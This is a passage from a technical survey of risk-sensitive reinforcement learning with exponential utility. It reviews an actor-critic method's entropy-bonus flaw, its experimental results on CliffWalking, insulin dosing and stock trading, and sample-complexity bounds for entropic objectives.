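| 1 | 2.37 | 1.77 | 1.38 | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.308 | 0.106 | 0.127 | 1.26 | 2.92 |
| 100 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.47 | 3.23 |

With little data, a moderately negative exponent cuts the error by more than half, but with more data, a large negative exponent makes it much larger. The benefit almost disappears at a temperature of 0.3, so it depends on the learning method as well as on the shortage of data.

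Jia cites two papers that extend this work. Xu, Gao and He (2025) study linear systems that a program controls while it is still learning. Dai, Dong, Jia and Zhou (2026) study how to set up exploration for power utility so that the problem stays solvable. The companion paper by Lleo and Runggaldier also extends this work by applying reinforcement learning to the fund manager's benchmark problem.

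### Exponential utility in reinforcement learning

*Beyond Expectation*, from November 2026, works in discrete time and keeps the exponent fixed at every step, as in the Hansen–Sargent recursion. One part of the program, the critic, estimates the value of the current policy. The other, the actor, tries two small, opposite changes to all the policy's parameters and moves towards the version that the critic scores higher.

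To avoid the logarithm of an average, the critic uses the entropy formula to replace log E_P[exp(pV)] with E_Q[pV] − D(Q‖P), where Q is a distribution over next states. The two are equal only when Q is P reweighted by exp(pV). But the program fits Q to the transitions it observes, so Q approaches P and the expression approaches E_P[pV], which has no adjustment for risk.

The program can't compute D(Q‖P), so it uses the log-likelihood of the observed transitions instead. The paper shows that, once Q equals P, the critic learns as if the reward were pr − βH, where r is the actual reward, β is the discount factor and H is the entropy of the next state, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Dividing by a negative p to return to units of reward gives r + βH/|p|. In this case, a supposedly risk-averse program receives a bonus for unpredictable transitions, which is the opposite of what the objective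 is meant to do. At p = −0.01 and β = 0.99, a step that leads to either of two states with equal chance earns a bonus of 69.

The experiments still matter because a program that has not finished learning Q may behave differently. In CliffWalking, a standard test, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the length of its final route over five runs. Entropic Q-learning is an older method for the same kind of objective.

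| Exponent p | *Beyond Expectation* | Entropic Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 17.0 ± 1.63 | 20.5 ± 3.79 |
| 0 | 15.45 ± 0.74 | not reported |
| 0.01 | 15.0 ± 0.0 | 15.5 ± 1.07 |

The agent with the negative exponent stays furthest from the cliff, as a risk-averse agent should. Its routes also vary most, as expected with an entropy bonus, but entropic Q-learning shows the same pattern without that bonus. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, the program with p = −0.01 keeps blood glucose stable even though its only input is the current glucose level. The risk-neutral and risk-seeking versions give too much insulin.

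The third main test uses data on US shares, with 2013 to 2019 for training, 2020 for choosing the exponent, and 2021 to 2023 for measuring results. The comparison method, DSAC-CVaR, learns the whole distribution of returns and concentrates on the worst outcomes.

| Method | Total return | Largest drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = −0.10 | 46% | 24.9% | −0.86 |
| p = −0.05 | 24% | 13.4% | −0.40 |
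| p = −0.01 (chosen on 2020 data) | 22% | 23.1% | 0.06 |
| p = 0 | −90% | 129.8% | −0.68 |
| DSAC-CVaR | 47% | 19.1% | 0.66 |

DSAC-CVaR beats the chosen exponent on all three measures. The figures are also inconsistent. A portfolio that gains 46 per cent over a period has a positive average return, so its Sharpe ratio cannot be negative when the safe rate is zero. The paper attributes the collapse at p = 0 and above to exponential amplification, but the program uses no exponential at p = 0. Unlimited borrowing together with overestimated returns is a more likely cause there.

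The paper suggests choosing the exponent by running the risk-neutral policy, setting p = ρ|mean|/variance with ρ between −1 and 1, and then checking that the third and fourth cumulants contribute little. At ρ = −1, the variance penalty is half the size of the mean. For a Kelly investor with constant coefficients and growth measured above the safe rate, this gives p = −½, which means holding two thirds of the Kelly position. But adding the same constant to every total reward changes the suggested exponent, even though it does not affect the decision.

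### How much data any method needs

*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2025) gives a lower bound on the number of samples any learning method needs to find a nearly optimal policy. The bound applies when the method can request sample transitions from any state and action, and rewards are between 0 and 1 per step. In the worst case, the number of samples grows at least like exp(|p|/(1 − β)), where 1/(1 − β) is the effective horizon. The paper also proves an upper bound for its own method, which grows like the square of this exponential.

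Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, closed the corresponding gap for problems with a fixed number of steps, in which the program learns from complete runs. If G is the largest total reward that any run can produce and ε is the acceptable error in the score, then for small ε the required number of runs is proportional to

(exp(|p|G) + exp(−|p|G) − 2)/(p²ε²)

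apart from logarithmic factors and the numbers of states, actions and steps. As p goes to zero this becomes G²/ε², the risk-neutral requirement. It is 9 per cent higher than that when |p|G = 1, about 220 times higher when |p|G = 10, and 1.2 million times higher when |p|G = 20.

The exponential growth comes from the relative variance of exp(pF), as it did for the plain estimate. For negative p and rewards between 0 and G, the relative variance is largest when F is 0 with probability about exp(−|p|G) and G otherwise. Success and failure then contribute equally to the expectation. At |p|G = 10, failure occurs about once in 22,000 runs, and a program with no failures in its data cannot distinguish a policy that avoids them from one that does not. With a positive exponent, rare successes cause the difficulty instead.

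In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) reduced the exponential factor in the discounted guarantee to match the one in the lower limit. The remaining gap between the guarantee and the limit grows only as a power of the effective horizon. At p = −1 and β = 0.95, the exponential factor falls from about 2 × 10^17 to 5 × 10^8.

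These are worst cases, and a problem without rare failures can be far easier, as it is for Jia's investor, whose log wealth is normal. But a program that has to work without such assumptions must keep |p| times the horizon moderate. If the horizon doubles, the exponent must be halved to keep the exponential factor the same.
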